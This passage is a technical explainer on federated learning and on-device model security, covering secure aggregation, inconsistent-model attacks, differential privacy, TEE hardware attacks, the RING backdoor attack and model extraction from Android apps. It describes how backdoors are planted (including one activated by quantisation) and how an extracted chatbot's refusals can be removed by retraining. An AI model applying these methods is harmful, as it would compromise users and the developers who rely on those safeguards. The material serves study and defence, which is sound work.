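Phones usually cannot contact each other directly, so the server relays their messages. To keep the masks secret from the server, the clients use Diffie-Hellman key agreement. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Client A picks the secret key 7 and publishes the remainder when 5<sup>7</sup> is divided by 23, which is 17. Client B picks 3 and publishes the remainder for 5<sup>3</sup>, which is 10. A then raises B's published number to the power 7, and B raises A's to the power 3. Both 10<sup>7</sup> and 17<sup>3</sup> leave the remainder 14, so 14 is their shared secret.

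The server sees only 17 and 10. With numbers of realistic size, it has no practical way to work out the secret from them. Each pair of clients feeds its shared secret into a pseudorandom generator, which produces one mask for each model parameter, so the clients exchange short keys instead of millions of masks.

### Clients that drop out

If C loses its connection after A and B have sent their numbers, the server has 23 + 89 = 112, or 12 after wrapping. The correct sum of A's and B's values is 7. The error comes from the masks 81 and 24, which C's number would have cancelled.

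To prepare for this, each client splits its secret key into shares and distributes them among the clients, encrypted so that the server cannot read them. Any group of clients above a set size can rebuild the key from its shares, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. If two shares should be enough, the client can draw a straight line whose height at zero is the key. With a key of 12 and a random slope of 3, the shares are the heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 15, 18 and 21. Any two of them determine the line and therefore the key. A single share is compatible with any key, as long as the calculation wraps around as before.

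When C drops out, A and B send the server their shares of C's key. The server rebuilds C's masks and subtracts 105 from 12, which gives −93, or 7 after wrapping.

This repair can expose C's private value if C was only slow. Suppose its number, 4, arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks. The server can add 105 and get 109, which wraps around to 9, C's private value. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) solves this with a second mask that each client chooses alone and also splits into shares. If C's personal mask is 50, it sends 54 instead of 4. The other clients reveal shares of a client's key if it has dropped out, or shares of its personal mask if it has finished. They never reveal both, so the personal mask still hides C's value if its message arrives late.

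Write *x<sub>u</sub>* for client *u*'s value, *b<sub>u</sub>* for the seed of its personal mask, *s<sub>u,v</sub>* for the secret it shares with client *v*, *G* for the pseudorandom generator and *R* for the modulus. The client sends

$$y_u = x_u + G(b_u) + \sum_{v>u} G(s_{u,v}) - \sum_{v<u} G(s_{u,v}) \pmod R .$$

The complete protocol has five steps:

1. The clients send public keys to the server, which forwards them to the other clients.
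2. Each client splits its secret key and the seed of its personal mask into shares and sends them, encrypted, through the server.
3. The clients send their masked updates.
4. The server lists the clients whose updates have arrived. The clients sign this list and check one another's signatures.
5. The remaining clients send the shares that the server needs to remove the leftover masks.

The fourth step is necessary only if the server might be malicious. Without it, the server could try to collect both kinds of share by telling some clients that C had finished and others that C had dropped out.

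### Cost and the need for identities

With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values per update, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from the larger modulus, because a sum of 1,024 such values can take up 26 bits. With 16,384 clients and about 17 million values, the factor is 1.98.

Each client also does more work as the number of clients grows, because it shares a secret with every other client. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (2020) describes a protocol that reduces this to polylogarithmic growth, so the work increases only slightly as the group expands.

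All these protections fail if the other clients are fake. A server that invents B and C knows their values and can subtract them from the total. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore require a public key infrastructure, a registry of the keys that clients use to verify one another's signatures. Hospitals in a joint project can exchange these keys by contract. Phones generally have no independent way to authenticate one another, so their users must trust whoever runs the registry.

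### What the total still reveals

A server can sometimes infer clients' individual values from their sum. If clients A, B and C each hold a value between 0 and 9 and the sum is 27, the server can infer that each value is 9. It can also work out A's value from any sum if B and C share theirs with it.

In a language model where clients change only the embeddings of words they have used, a change in the total for a word shows that somebody typed it. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that the server cannot tell who did. Hiding who typed the word helps if it is the name of a disease, but much less if it is a password or an unusual surname.

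A server might also compare totals from many rounds in which different clients took part. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an earlier attack of this kind. The attack works only if the server sends out the same model every round and knows who took part in each, and if clients reuse the same data. Phones that take part only once are therefore safe from it, but a small group of institutions might not be.

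### Isolating one client with inconsistent models

Pasquini and colleagues found a much simpler attack that takes a single round and works with any number of clients. The server sends the real global model to the target client and a sabotaged model to everyone else. The sabotaged model always produces a zero update, so the sum contains only the target's contribution. In the example, B and C would submit 0 instead of 2 and 9, and the server would receive a total of 5.

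The sabotage works because inactive ReLU units have zero gradients. If the server sets a layer's weights to zero and its biases to zero or below, no training example can activate the layer, so all its gradients are zero. In a simple network, the gradients of every other layer are also zero, except those of the final layer's biases. Pasquini and colleagues found that ignoring these remaining gradients did not hinder image reconstruction.

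The attack is consistent with the security proof for secure aggregation, which shows that the server learns only the sum of the clients' inputs. The proof takes those inputs as given, but in federated learning the server influences them through the model it sends out.

The target sees nothing unusual, but the clients with sabotaged models can easily notice that their entire update is zero. If they refuse to continue, too few clients remain to complete the protocol, and the target's update stays hidden.

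Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a stealthier version, which tests whether the target trained on a particular photograph. The server trains a unit in the target's model to respond only to that photograph and disables the same unit in everyone else's model. A nonzero total gradient for that unit then indicates that the target trained on the photograph. In a small image network, this involved only two parameters, about 0.0007% of the total. Honest updates also contain many zeros, so two more do not stand out.

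The attack detected every photograph that was in the batch, but similar pictures sometimes caused false alarms. Overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 pictures and at least 96% in the worst configuration. The attacker needs a set of similar images to train the detector, but these images can come from a different dataset.

Clients can block both versions by checking that they all received the same model. Each client signs a short digest of its model and sends it to the others through the server. A client stops if it receives a digest that differs from its own. This check requires the registry of keys described above and sometimes an extra exchange of messages.

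Alternatively, each client can derive its masks from both the shared secret and the model it received. Masks then cancel only between clients with identical models. If the server sends A a different model, A might calculate the masks 62 and 15 while B and C still use 37 and 81. A would send 82, and the server would get a total of 75, from which it would learn nothing. The method adds no communication rounds.

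These checks would also stop LOKI, which gives each client different filters, but not a server that sends the same malicious model to everyone. They are also hard to apply in asynchronous systems, where clients deliberately train on different versions of the model. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) still listed inconsistent models as a threat and recommended checking that all clients have the same model.

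### What differential privacy guarantees

Secure aggregation conceals who contributed what, but it places no limit on what the total reveals. Differential privacy does. Let *M* be a training procedure that includes random noise, and let *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *A* of possible results,

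$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in A]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in A]+\delta .$$

Adding or removing the record hardly changes how likely any result is. Epsilon (ε) sets the largest factor by which that probability may change. The factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

Differential privacy directly limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. If δ is negligible, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most 73% when ε is 1, but to as much as 99.3% when ε is 5. These are worst-case limits, and a real attack may achieve far less.

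Delta (δ) allows for a small probability that the limit on ε does not hold. It must be much smaller than one divided by the number of people. Otherwise, a procedure that picked one person at random from a million and published all their data could qualify as differentially private with a δ of one in a million.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a person has typed 200 messages and each message has an ε of 0.1, the combined limit for that person can be as high as 20. A keyboard developer should therefore protect everything a user contributes as a single record, which researchers call user-level or client-level privacy. Protecting each record separately may be enough for a hospital, because a record usually belongs to one patient and the hospital does not need to hide that it is taking part. Client-level privacy still counts a person with two phones as two clients.

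### Clipping and noise in federated averaging

To protect whole clients, the server limits the length of each update to a threshold *M* and adds random noise to the sum. The clipping is the same as in the defence against poisoning, but here its purpose is to cap the effect of any one client, so that a known amount of noise can hide it. With *m* clients of equal weight, the new model is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{m}\text{clip}_M(\Delta_k)+\mathcal N(0,z^2M^2 I)\right).$$

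The last term is normally distributed noise with standard deviation *zM* for each parameter. A larger *z* gives more privacy and less accuracy. Each round uses up part of the privacy budget, so longer training requires more noise for the same final ε.

Suppose three clients send updates of +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1, and the clipping threshold is 0.3. Clipping reduces the first update to +0.3, and the average is 0.067. If *z* is 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than the average itself. With 6,500 clients, as in the older Gboard system, the standard deviation would be about 0.00005. This is why client-level privacy works much better for large populations of phones than for a project among five hospitals.

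To protect single records instead, each client clips the gradient of every training example and adds noise before it sends anything. This method, DP-SGD, also works for small groups if each member has enough data.

### Who adds the noise

In central differential privacy, the server adds the noise, and clients have to trust it to do so. Pasquini and colleagues note that a malicious server can skip this step.

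With local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update, so it does not have to trust the server. But the noise adds up across clients. If 6,500 clients each add as much noise as the server would have added to the entire sum, the total noise is about 81 times (√6,500) as large.

As a compromise, each client can add a small share of the noise while secure aggregation hides the individual updates. If each of the 6,500 clients adds noise with 1/81 of the required standard deviation, the sum has the right amount. However, a server that isolates one client's update by sending out inconsistent models gets that update with only 1/81 of the intended noise. The two protections depend on each other, and both depend on clients checking that they have the same model.

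### Privacy budgets in practice

Google reported in 2024 that more than 30 of Gboard's language models had user-level differential privacy guarantees, with a δ of 10<sup>−10</sup> and values of ε from 0.994 to 13.69. With the lowest ε, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a user's data was used in training can become at most about 73% sure. With the highest, the limit is above 99.999%, so the guarantee alone rules out very little. Because models described as "trained with differential privacy" can have such different guarantees, the description is not enough to judge how well they protect users. The US standards institute NIST has published guidance on evaluating such claims.

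The loss of accuracy is harder to establish for a deployed system. Both models in Google's live test of its newer system had differential privacy, so the test did not measure how much adding noise reduces accuracy.

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory tests of models trained on handwritten digits, with each client adding noise to protect single records. Without any filter for malicious updates, accuracy was about 92% when ε was 10 or 5 and 84% when it was 1. These runs included a backdoor attack, but it had little effect on ordinary accuracy. Accuracy collapsed when ε was 0.5.

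### Aggregation inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server can also keep the operator from seeing updates or leaving out the noise. In 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* described how to divide federated learning between TEEs, ordinary servers and phones as an open question. In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), Eichner, Ramage and colleagues proposed running the server's calculations in TEEs with open-source code. They argued that cryptographic aggregation scales poorly, remains vulnerable to fake clients, and gives a worse balance between noise and accuracy.

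*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes how a device can check such a server before sending it any data. The operator publishes the program and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The device checks that the TEE is running a program with this hash, that the program's settings are acceptable, and that the encryption key comes from the TEE. If the operator removed the line that adds noise, the hash would change and devices would not send their data.

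TEEs also remove the need for clients to exchange masks within the same round. According to *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), devices can upload at different times, and the approach could extend to large language models. But devices have to come online to contribute, so the training data still over-represents phones that are often available.

This design's security depends on the hardware. In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three physical attacks on server TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, someone with access to the machine inserts a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts data in memory, but on the affected servers the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. WireTap and TEE.fail use these repetitions to work out secret keys. Battering RAM redirects memory accesses so that the attacker can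 capture encrypted data and put it back later.

TEE.fail extended this type of attack to DDR5, the current generation of server memory, with equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers extracted keys that Intel's processors use for remote attestation. An operator with such a key could run any program, and phones would still accept it as the approved one. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of these products' protections.

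That exclusion matters more in federated learning than in ordinary cloud computing. TEEs are used here partly to protect users from the server's operator, and the operator or its hosting company has physical access to the servers. TEEs still help against remote intruders and against employees who cannot enter the data centre. But a TEE failure would be more serious in Google's newer system than in the older one, because phones now upload encrypted training data instead of gradients.

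### Why hidden updates are hard to filter

Secure aggregation hides malicious updates as well as honest ones. In the first example, client C could submit 60 instead of 9. The server would still receive three random-looking numbers, and the total would be 67. The server could not tell which client had cheated, or whether any had. The filters described earlier therefore do not work on masked updates. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can submit any parameters.

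Differential privacy may help against poisoning, because clipping limits how far an attacker can move the model and noise can drown out a weak backdoor. Several earlier studies reported that it made models more robust, but Li and colleagues challenged this conclusion in June 2026 for systems in which the clients add the noise.

They first tested two simple strategies, adding the prescribed noise and leaving it out. The noise makes an attacker hard to distinguish from honest clients but weakens the backdoor. Without it, the backdoor stays strong, but some filters detect that the update looks different. Their own attack, RING, gets both advantages by using noise that cancels, much like the masks in secure aggregation.

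Each malicious client *j* in a group of *g* draws random noise *z<sub>j</sub>* and subtracts the group's average:

$$\zeta_j=z_j-\frac{1}{g}\sum_{k=1}^{g}z_k .$$

Suppose four attackers each want to move a parameter by +0.2, and they draw the noise values +3, −1, +2 and −2. They subtract the average, 0.5, from each value to get +2.5, −1.5, +1.5 and −2.5. The server receives +2.7, −1.3, +1.7 and −2.3, which look like honest updates with a lot of noise. The noise cancels in the sum, leaving 0.8, or four times 0.2.

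In the main experiments, the server chose 30 of 120 clients per round, and 20% of them were malicious. Li and colleagues used three image datasets and one of short text messages, with heterogeneous data and six filters. RING's average success rate was 90.3%, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added the normal noise and 51.9% for those who added none. The table gives the results for handwritten digits with an ε of 5 and six malicious clients per round. Because there are ten digits, a rate near 10% means the backdoor had practically no effect.

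| Filter | Attackers add normal noise | Attackers add no noise | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSight | 95.6% | 10.7% | 100.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| FLAME | 69.3% | 11.4% | 100.0% |
| MESAS | 79.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| FreqFed | 12.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| FLShield | 82.2% | 91.9% | 100.0% |

Some filters kept a larger share of malicious updates than of honest ones. FLAME, for example, kept 92% of RING's updates but only 44% of the honest ones. This is probably because subtracting the group's average makes the malicious noise slightly smaller. With six attackers, its variance is five sixths of the normal value, which puts a malicious update a little closer to each honest update than honest updates are to one another. A filter that looks for outliers will then tend to remove honest clients.

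### Where the hidden backdoor fails

RING needs honest clients to add enough noise to hide the malicious updates. When Li and colleagues reduced the noise by raising ε to 10, RING's success rate fell to between 11% and 14% against Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed, but stayed above 99% against the other three filters. A much lower clipping threshold, which also reduces the noise, had a similar effect. If only the server adds noise, honest clients' updates contain no added noise for the attackers to imitate.

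RING's success also depends on the number of attackers. Two attackers working together have to use exactly opposite noise, which some filters detect. Against MESAS, RING succeeded 3.9% of the time with two attackers and 93.5% with four. When the server chose clients at random, the success rate exceeded 97% when 20% of clients were malicious and ranged from 81% to 98% when 10% were. At 5%, it was lower and less consistent.

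These shares are far above the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for phones. If the older Gboard system selected phones uniformly, an attacker with 100 phones could expect two of them to be selected together in fewer than one of the 3,000 rounds. The attack is much more plausible in a project among institutions, or where an attacker can register many fake clients.

Li and colleagues also tried several countermeasures. Discarding some updates at random reduced the model's accuracy more than it reduced the attack's success. Adding extra noise on the server lowered the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 42.5%, but accuracy on normal digits fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, barely better than guessing.

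A strict deadline could exclude attackers who need time to coordinate. The researchers estimate that an honest client would take about 5.9 seconds and an attacker about 6.7. The deadline would work only if all clients had similar hardware and connections. Attackers could probably avoid most of the delay by agreeing on random seeds in advance, as clients do in secure aggregation.

Under secure aggregation, the server cannot apply any of the six filters, so attackers do not need RING. They can leave out the noise and submit the backdoor at full strength.

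### Checking updates without seeing them

RoFL, which Burkhalter and colleagues proposed in 2021, restores one of the missing checks. Each client adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the length of the hidden update is within a limit without revealing anything else about the update. If the limit in the first example were 9, client C could not produce a valid proof for 60. Other systems split each update between two servers that check its validity together.

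A proof of an update's length has the same weakness as clipping, because it doesn't restrict the update's direction. Noise added by clients also makes the length limit less useful. Suppose honest updates have a length of at most 1 before noise, and each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of a million parameters. The noise alone has a length of about 10, so the limit has to be at least that high. An attacker who leaves out the noise can then submit a backdoor update about ten times as long as any honest update before noise.

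DP-BREM, which Gu, Li and Xiong published in 2025, combines robustness and privacy. The server uses a running average of each client's updates over many rounds, so random variation in honest updates partly averages out and small changes that an attacker repeats in the same direction become more visible. The server limits how much each client's average can change the result, then adds noise to the total. A variant uses cryptography so that clients do not have to trust the server with their updates or the noise.

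This method needs clients that take part repeatedly, so it suits institutions better than phones. It protects single records and adds noise to the total instead of to each update, which removes the cover that RING relies on. Li and colleagues did not include it among the six filters they tested, so they did not measure its resistance to coordinated attackers of this kind.

Filters could also run inside a TEE, which can inspect individual updates without revealing them to the operator. This avoids computationally heavy proofs and allows any of the rules from the earlier section, including those that compare the updates' directions. However, those rules still make the same errors, and the updates stay private only if the hardware is secure.

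## How models on devices are copied, fooled and altered

Secure aggregation and trusted execution environments (TEEs) protect what clients send to the server, but the finished model is sent to phones, whose owners can unpack the app, watch it run and query it as often as they like. An attacker can study the app on their own phone, so copying the model does not require access to a victim's device. In *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider attacks on the stored model more practical than attacks that depend on controlling another user's inputs.

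### Reading the model file

An Android app is an archive that anyone can unpack with free software. An unencrypted model is one of the files inside, often recognisable by an extension such as ".tflite", used by Google's TensorFlow Lite framework. An attacker can copy the file and load it into their own program.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, automated the search with a tool called ModelXRay. It looks for machine learning libraries in an app, then for files whose name, folder and size suggest a model. To judge whether a file is encrypted, it calculates the file's entropy:

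$$H=-\sum_{i=0}^{255}p_i\log_2 p_i .$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the file's bytes that have the value *i*. Entropy is 0 if all the bytes are the same and 8 if all 256 possible values are equally common. Encryption makes a file look random, so its entropy is close to 8. Unencrypted models usually had an entropy between 3.5 and 7.5, and the researchers set the threshold at 7.99. Compressed files also have high entropy, so the tool excludes them by file type.

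### How common unprotected models are

Two later surveys used ModelXRay or built on its method. For *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) examined popular Google Play apps and checked by hand that each one used a model on the phone. For *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran ModelXRay on apps from several Android stores.

| Survey | Apps searched | Models or apps found | Share with no protection |
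|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 from US and Chinese app stores | 1,468 apps | 41% of apps |
| Ren and colleagues | 427,471 free apps, as of September 2021 | 1,511 apps with 15,435 models | 27% of apps, 61% of models |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 210,000 packages from 2020 onwards | About 16,500 models, 3,000 of them distinct | 49% of models, 34% of distinct models |

The surveys count different things, so these percentages do not show a trend. Apps in Ren and colleagues' sample contained about ten models on average, so a few apps with many plain files can raise the share of models without raising the share of apps much. Many apps also share the same models, which is why Nayan and colleagues' figure falls when they count each model once.

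The surveys also define protection differently. Sun and colleagues counted only encryption. In Ren and colleagues' sample, 68% of apps used a custom file format that common tools could not read, and only 6% used encryption. As many as 94% would therefore count as unprotected under Sun and colleagues' definition.

In a test on 438 apps, ModelXRay also missed 30 of the 219 known to use machine learning, mostly because they used uncommon frameworks. That is a miss rate of 13.7%. Sun and colleagues report 6.8% because they divide by all 438 apps, including those without machine learning.

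More recent work has not replaced these counts. In *ASGARD*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) cite earlier surveys as evidence that many models are unprotected, and Huang, Zheng and colleagues review published attacks without surveying apps. Nayan and colleagues' yearly results end in 2023, so even the newest figures provide little evidence about the language models that developers have since begun to put on phones.

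### Reading the model from memory

Encrypting the file does not hide the model while it runs. An attacker can start the app on their own phone, trigger the feature that uses the model, and save the part of memory that holds it. Sun and colleagues did this with Frida, a free tool that inserts code into a running app. Their program monitors the functions that load a model and searches memory for markers of known file formats.

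This worked in 18 of 29 cases, or 62%, although the abstract gives 66%. The 18 models appeared in 347 apps because many developers had used the same commercial software. Some owners had encrypted their models several times, but the decrypted version was still loaded into memory.

Nayan and colleagues later tried the same tool on ten encrypted models and got no complete, usable copies. Some apps blocked Frida or never started the model. Others required a phone number from a particular country, and banking apps required a local account. These obstacles are a much bigger problem for researchers who want to test many apps than for a criminal who is interested in one bank and can open an account there.

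Other failures were technical. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in a small trial. In some cases the app used an unfamiliar decryption function, so the program searched the wrong part of memory. In others, the copy lacked information about how to prepare the inputs and interpret the outputs.

Ren and colleagues avoided both problems by using the app's own code to run the model. Their tool, DeMistify, finds the library that runs the model and traces which functions in the rest of the app call it. It then writes a script that calls those functions in the right order with the attacker's inputs.

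One example is a finance app with more than 100,000 installations that lets customers log in with their face. In the app, one function checks the software licence and loads the model, and another passes the model a picture. The attacker's script calls the first function and then the second. The app itself verifies the licence and loads the model, so the attacker doesn't need to understand the model file, whatever its format.

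DeMistify obtained correct results from 1,250 of the 1,511 apps (83%). It succeeded with 92% of the apps that used custom formats and 45% of those that used encryption. Generating a script took about a minute on average. The attacker gets a working service but not necessarily the model's parameters, so some of the attacks below would still require another step.

### Training an imitation

An attacker who can only query a model can still copy its behaviour. For a simple model, a few queries reveal the parameters exactly. Suppose the output is *ax*<sub>1</sub> + *bx*<sub>2</sub> + *c*, and the secret values of *a*, *b* and *c* are 3, −2 and 1. The input (0, 0) gives 1, which is *c*. The input (1, 0) gives 4, so *a* is 3, and (0, 1) gives −1, so *b* is −2.

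This is rarely practical for a large neural network. The attacker instead collects many inputs *x<sub>i</sub>*, records the model's answers *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), and trains a new network *g* to give the same answers:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \ell\big(g_\theta(x_i),\,f(x_i)\big).$$

Here θ stands for the new network's parameters, and ℓ measures how far its answer is from the original's. The attacker does not need correct labels for the inputs, because the original model's answers serve as the labels.

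Ren and colleagues tested this on an app that estimates whether a person is smiling. They used DeMistify to collect the app's answers for up to 24,000 portraits, trained an imitation of its model on them, and altered pictures slightly to fool the imitation. They then tried the altered pictures on the original model. About 11% of the attempts succeeded when the imitation was trained on 3,000 portraits and about 42% when it was trained on 24,000, so even an imperfect imitation was useful to an attacker.

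Nayan and colleagues doubt that query attacks are practical on devices, since even 10,000 queries noticeably increase power consumption and a defender might stop them. This objection is reasonable when malware runs on someone else's phone, but it doesn't apply when attackers use their own phones, because no one else is there to notice the increased power consumption.

Nayan and colleagues also tried ML-Doctor, an existing set of query attacks that reached 92% to 94% accuracy in its original laboratory setting. Eight models from real apps were in a suitable format, but ML-Doctor's software could not load any of them. The tool was therefore hard to reuse, and the test did not show whether the models could resist the attack.

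### Side channels

Attackers can also learn about a model through side channels, which are physical traces of its calculations such as timing, power consumption or memory activity. Side channels are most useful when the attacker cannot read the model's memory directly, for instance because the model runs inside a TEE.

DeepCache, one of the attacks in Huang, Zheng and colleagues' review, uses the processor's cache, a small and very fast memory that programs share. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, lets the model run, and measures how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means the model has pushed that data out of the cache. Different types of layer use memory in different patterns, so the attacker can work out how the network is built.

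In another attack from the review, the attacker records how much power the phone uses when running known models, trains a classifier on the recordings, and uses it to identify the structure of an unknown model. The structure helps the attacker choose the right kind of network for an imitation, but it is not itself a working copy.

Nayan and colleagues' replication study is the most useful check on claims about side-channel attacks. They reproduced the published results of DeepSniffer, which infers a network's structure from memory activity, but the attack failed on models from real apps because the recorded data were in an incompatible format. They could not run DeepSteal, which recovers parameters by exploiting faults in memory chips, because it supported only four outdated types of hardware. While so many models are stored unencrypted in apps, copying them directly is easier than using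 a side channel.

### What an attacker can do with a copy

A stolen model can save a competitor the cost of collecting data and training its own. Sun and colleagues estimate that the model's owner can lose millions of dollars. The apps they studied used models for face recognition, bank cards and malware detection, and a copy of such a model can help someone get past a security check.

With the parameters, the attacker can calculate exactly how each part of an input affects the result. The fast gradient sign method, which Ren and colleagues used against their imitation, changes every input value by the same small amount:

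$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right).$$

Here *x* is the original input, *L* is the model's error measured against the correct answer, and ε is the size of the change. The attacker uses the sign to decide whether to increase or decrease each input value to make the error larger.

Suppose a face check accepts a picture if the score 0.5*x*<sub>1</sub> − 0.8*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.3*x*<sub>3</sub> is above zero. An impostor's picture has the values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so its score is −0.02 and the app rejects it. The attacker raises the first and third values by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.02. The score rises by 0.032 to 0.012, and the app accepts the picture.

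A real picture has thousands of values, so the changes can be much smaller. If 3,000 values each had a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, changing each value by 0.001 would shift the score by 1.5.

File formats for phones usually leave out the functions for calculating gradients, because an app only needs predictions. This is a weak barrier to attackers, who can use REOM, another tool in Huang, Zheng and colleagues' review, to convert such a file back into a format that supports gradients. Smart App Attack instead looks for the public model that a developer used to build the private one, and uses it to make a close substitute. It fooled the models in 38 of 53 real Android apps.

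Huang, Zheng and colleagues caution that the attacker still has to get the altered input into the app. A stranger normally can't control what someone photographs with their own phone, but this isn't an obstacle when the attacker owns the phone. Someone trying to pass a bank's identity check with another person's face chooses the pictures and can prepare them in advance using a copy of the model.

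A copy also makes membership inference easier, because the attacker can measure the model's error on any record without sending the record to a service that might log it. Moon and colleagues name training data leakage and financial loss as the two main harms of a stolen model.

An attacker may also want to remove a language model's safety behaviour. A chatbot learns during training to refuse certain requests, so this behaviour is stored in its parameters. Someone who has those parameters can train the model further on examples in which it complies. They can also delete any separate filter in the app.

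An online service can keep such a filter on its own server, where users cannot remove it. If someone finds a way round it, the operator can correct the model for all users at once. The maker of an on-device model can release a better version, but cannot recall copies that people have already extracted.

### Models whose weights are public

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. Google does so with its Gemma family, which includes two variants for phones. If an app uses such a model unchanged, extracting it gives an attacker nothing they could not download.

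| Attacker's aim | Model behind a network service | Private model on a phone | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| To copy it | Needs many queries, which the operator can limit | Can extract it or query it without limit | Can download it |
| To compute adversarial inputs | Needs an imitation or many trials | Can use the extracted parameters | Can use the published parameters |
| To remove refusals | Needs permission to train the model further | Can retrain an extracted copy | Can retrain a downloaded copy |

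It no longer makes sense to try to keep these models secret, but the app's users still need to know that nobody has tampered with the version on their phones.

Public weights can also help attackers steal private ones. Developers often start from a public language model and train it a little further on their own data, which changes most parameters only slightly. Some protection schemes keep part of the private model in a TEE and give the phone's faster, unprotected chips a disguised version of the rest. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that an attack called ArrowMatch defeats lightweight disguises by comparing the directions of the disguised weights with those of the public model's weights.

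Suppose the public model contains the weight vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3). Further training has changed the first to (3.1, 4.0), and the scheme has shuffled the vectors and doubled their lengths. The attacker sees (6.2, 8.0) in the disguised model. The cosine between this vector and (3, 4) is 0.9999, but for (4, −3) it is 0.016, so (3, 4) must be the match.

The disguised vector is 2.02 times as long as the public one. Dividing by this factor gives about (3.06, 3.95), close to the private values. An attacker needs the public model to do this, because the disguised weights alone do not reveal their original order or length.

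### Changing the stored model

An attacker who can write to the model file can change what the app does without touching the rest of its code. The standard TensorFlow Lite software treats model files as read-only, but nothing in the files prevents other software from changing them. Google publishes a description of the file format, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues used in THEMIS to take a model apart, change its parameters and reassemble it.

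THEMIS inserts watermarks into models to help owners prove that the models are theirs. Each watermark is a backdoor with a secret trigger. THEMIS computes the model's new parameters without normal training, replaces the model in the app and rebuilds the package. It succeeded with 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81%), including apps that recognise skin cancer, safety gear and banknotes.

This is good evidence that attackers could alter many stored models, but it overstates how easily they could do so unnoticed. THEMIS assumes that an app store carries out the changes with the developer's permission. Without information about what the model's outputs mean, watermarking could also reduce accuracy on normal inputs by up to 12.76 percentage points, which users might notice. In a related attack, TYPHON, researchers rewrote parameters to reduce accuracy or plant a backdoor.

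DeepPayload, an earlier attack, leaves the original parameters alone and adds a second branch to the network. This branch looks for a trigger in the input. In simplified form, the altered model computes

$$f'(x)=(1-d(x))\,f(x)+d(x)\,t ,$$

where *f*(*x*) is the original answer, *t* is the attacker's chosen answer, and *d*(*x*) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. For a picture without the trigger, the altered model gives exactly the original answer, provided the detector makes no mistake. Testing accuracy would not reveal the change, but comparing the file with the original would.

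### Repackaged apps

An attacker also has to get the altered model onto other people's phones. One way is to rebuild the app and offer it as a free or improved version on an unofficial download site. Victims have to install it as a new app, because Android will not accept it as an update to the genuine one without the developer's signing key, which the attacker does not have. Malware that already controls a phone can instead replace the model file.

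An attacker may not need to change the model. Sang and colleagues, whose work Huang, Zheng and colleagues also review, inserted code into the steps that prepare a picture for the model, such as resizing it, rotating it or adjusting its colours. If the code turns every picture upside down, the model may give wrong answers even though its file is intact, so a check on the model file alone would miss the attack.

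### Compromised model updates

Many apps download their models after installation, which keeps the initial package small and lets the developer improve the model without updating the app. Someone who breaks into the download server can deliver an altered model to genuine apps. An encrypted connection does not prevent this, because the phone is connected to the right server. The app has to check that the developer signed the model, and the signing key must not be stored on the download server.

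Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a model that obviously fails. It is less useful against a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally for the first group of users unless one of them encounters the trigger.

An attacker can also tamper with a model before the developer prepares it for phones. Developers usually quantise a model, rounding its parameters so that each takes up less memory. Ma and colleagues designed a backdoor that is inactive in the full-precision model and activates after standard rounding to 8-bit numbers.

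For example, suppose a unit adds up ten weights of 0.26 when the trigger is present and turns on if the total exceeds 2.8. In the original model the total is 2.6, so the unit stays off. If the developer rounds the weights to the nearest tenth, each becomes 0.3 and the total rises to 3.0, which turns the unit on.

A developer who downloads a model from a public collection and tests it only before quantisation would miss a backdoor that quantisation activates. Testing the quantised model gives a better chance of finding the backdoor, but only if the tests include the trigger or the developer examines how quantisation has changed the model's behaviour.

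Poisoned training can also make a model slower and less energy-efficient. Some chips save energy by skipping calculations that involve zeros. Wang and colleagues trained a model to produce fewer zeros, which increased energy use and response time on mobile processors without reducing accuracy. Huang, Zheng and colleagues note that the attack may have no effect on a chip that does not skip zeros.

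### Instructions hidden in content

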